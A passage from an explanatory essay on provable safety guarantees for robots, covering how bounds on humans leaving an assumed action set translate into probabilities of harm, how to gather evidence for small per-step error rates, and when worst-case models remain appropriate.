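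People may also switch off a safety system that gets in their way. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any burdensome safety measure gives people an incentive to disregard it. Suppose one filter prevents every collision while it is on, but stops the robot so often that staff turn it off for a tenth of the working day. If hazards are spread evenly over the day, it prevents 90% of collisions. A filter that misses one collision in a hundred but annoys nobody, and so stays on all day, prevents 99%.

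Switching off the main system can be dangerous in itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

### From a proof to a probability of harm

A designer who excludes some human actions can still say something about the risk that remains. Suppose the designer has proved that the robot harms nobody while everyone stays within the allowed action set. If the rest of the model is correct, harm can happen only after somebody leaves the set, so

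P(harm) = P(someone leaves the set) × P(harm, if someone leaves the set)

The last factor is at most 1, so the chance of harm is at most the chance that somebody acts outside the set. The designer no longer needs to know how likely each human action is, only how often people act outside the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply this idea to a robot or AI system that acts in n steps. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety stays safe throughout with a probability of at least

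(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and n at 100,000, this comes to 90.5%. The formula assumes that ε still applies at each step when nothing has gone wrong so far. Without that assumption, the designer can add up the risks of all the steps, which gives a lower limit of 1 − nε, or 90%.

Even a one-in-a-million error rate per step adds up, because a robot that replans ten times a second takes 100,000 steps in less than three hours. The table shows the guaranteed chance of staying safe over longer periods.

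| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | 2.8 hours (100,000 steps) | 28 hours (1 million steps) | A year of eight-hour days (105 million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 90.5% | 37% | practically 0% |
| One in 100 million | 99.9% | 99% | 35% |
| One in a billion | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

These are lower limits, and a real robot would probably do much better, because most people who break into a run don't hit a robot. If only one in a thousand departures from the set led to harm, then even with ε at one in a million, the robot would have about a 90% chance of harming nobody that year. But the proof doesn't supply the one-in-a-thousand figure, so the designer would need separate evidence for it.

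Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This reduces n for each approval, but risk still accumulates across periods. Ten periods, each with a 90.5% guarantee, have a combined guarantee of only 37%. Renewal helps if engineers use data recorded in one period to correct the model for the next.

### Evidence for a small ε

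The simplest evidence is a count of independent encounters. If engineers watch N of them and nobody leaves the allowed set, they can be 95% confident that people leave it in fewer than about 3/N of encounters. By the same rule, the million miles in Dalrymple and colleagues' example support an upper bound of about three failures per million miles, rather than one.

Successive steps aren't independent, because somebody who is running now will probably still be running a tenth of a second later. It makes more sense to count whole encounters. If an encounter lasts ten seconds, or 100 steps, an ε of one in a million allows about one departure in 10,000 encounters, and engineers would need to see 30,000 encounters without one. For an ε of one in a billion, they would need 30 million.

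Counting departures has a big advantage over counting injuries, because engineers can do it before anyone gets hurt. They could use a camera to measure how fast people walk in the cafeteria before a robot goes in. The count can also expose a bad assumption quickly. Koschi and Althoff's sensors recorded pedestrians exceeding the limit of 2 metres per second in 5.83% of detections. That rate would rule out any useful ε for the limit unless nearly all of those readings were errors.

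Assumptions based on physical limits need much less data to justify. Nobody has ever run at 15 metres per second, so a designer can exclude that speed without observing 30 million encounters. The assumption that people will be polite or obey traffic law has no such support, and people may stop doing so once they learn how the robot behaves.

Evidence from one place may also be a poor guide to another. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep comparing the model with what the robot observes, and treat places with too little data as uncertified. This is a research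 agenda, not yet a tested system, but it suggests that a designer should estimate ε separately for each place. Groups such as children also need separate estimates, because an overall average can hide their behaviour.

Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest assumptions that still guarantee safety, but a designer may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor. One critic in the discussion of Ammann's post objected that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. That would be fair if the guarantee were unconditional, but a guarantee that depends on what people do can lapse, and a monitor can detect and count the lapses.

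Counting how often people do something can't give a reliable ε for someone who is trying to defeat the system. The men who blocked a Waymo in San Francisco knew it would stop for them, and it didn't help the woman inside that other people rarely do this. If a hostile person could use an action to cause serious harm, its rarity among ordinary people isn't a good enough reason to leave it out of the model.

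### When a full worst case remains right

According to Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi was criticising, defended maximin for people who care very little about gaining more than a guaranteed minimum and reject any option that might leave them with less, however small the chance. Some robots are in a similar position. A cleaning robot that works in an empty office at night and meets a guard twice a shift loses perhaps a minute by stopping whenever the guard could reach it, so its designer has little reason to gather evidence for a shorter list of what the guard might do.

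A worst-case model of users also works well when the machine can enforce the safe outcome by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens. These guarantees hold whatever users request, because they cover only what the machine does in response. A robot in a crowd can't prevent every collision by itself, because collisions also depend on where people walk.

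Refusing too much still does harm. Ammann describes a test that would approve a virus only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to get into cells. But it may be acceptable to delay a therapy to prevent an epidemic, especially if nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that statistical guarantees do not rule out events that are extremely unlikely but catastrophic.

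A designer can also use the longer list only for the backup. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the main system has to meet a full specification in the situations its designers planned for. The backup has to meet a smaller specification, but under weaker assumptions about its surroundings. Similarly, a pavement robot could plan its route assuming that people walk at up to 2 metres per second, while its backup guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before anyone moving at up to 4 metres per second could reach it.

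The longer list still constrains the main planner in this arrangement because, as with any safety filter, the main planner has to keep the robot where its backup still works. With the same braking and reaction time as before, a robot that drives at 0.3 metres per second needs about 0.9 metres of clearance if people move at up to 2 metres per second, and about 1.7 metres if they move at up to 4. If the backup covers runners, the robot can't drive through a gap that leaves it only a metre from the nearest person, even if everyone in sight is standing still.
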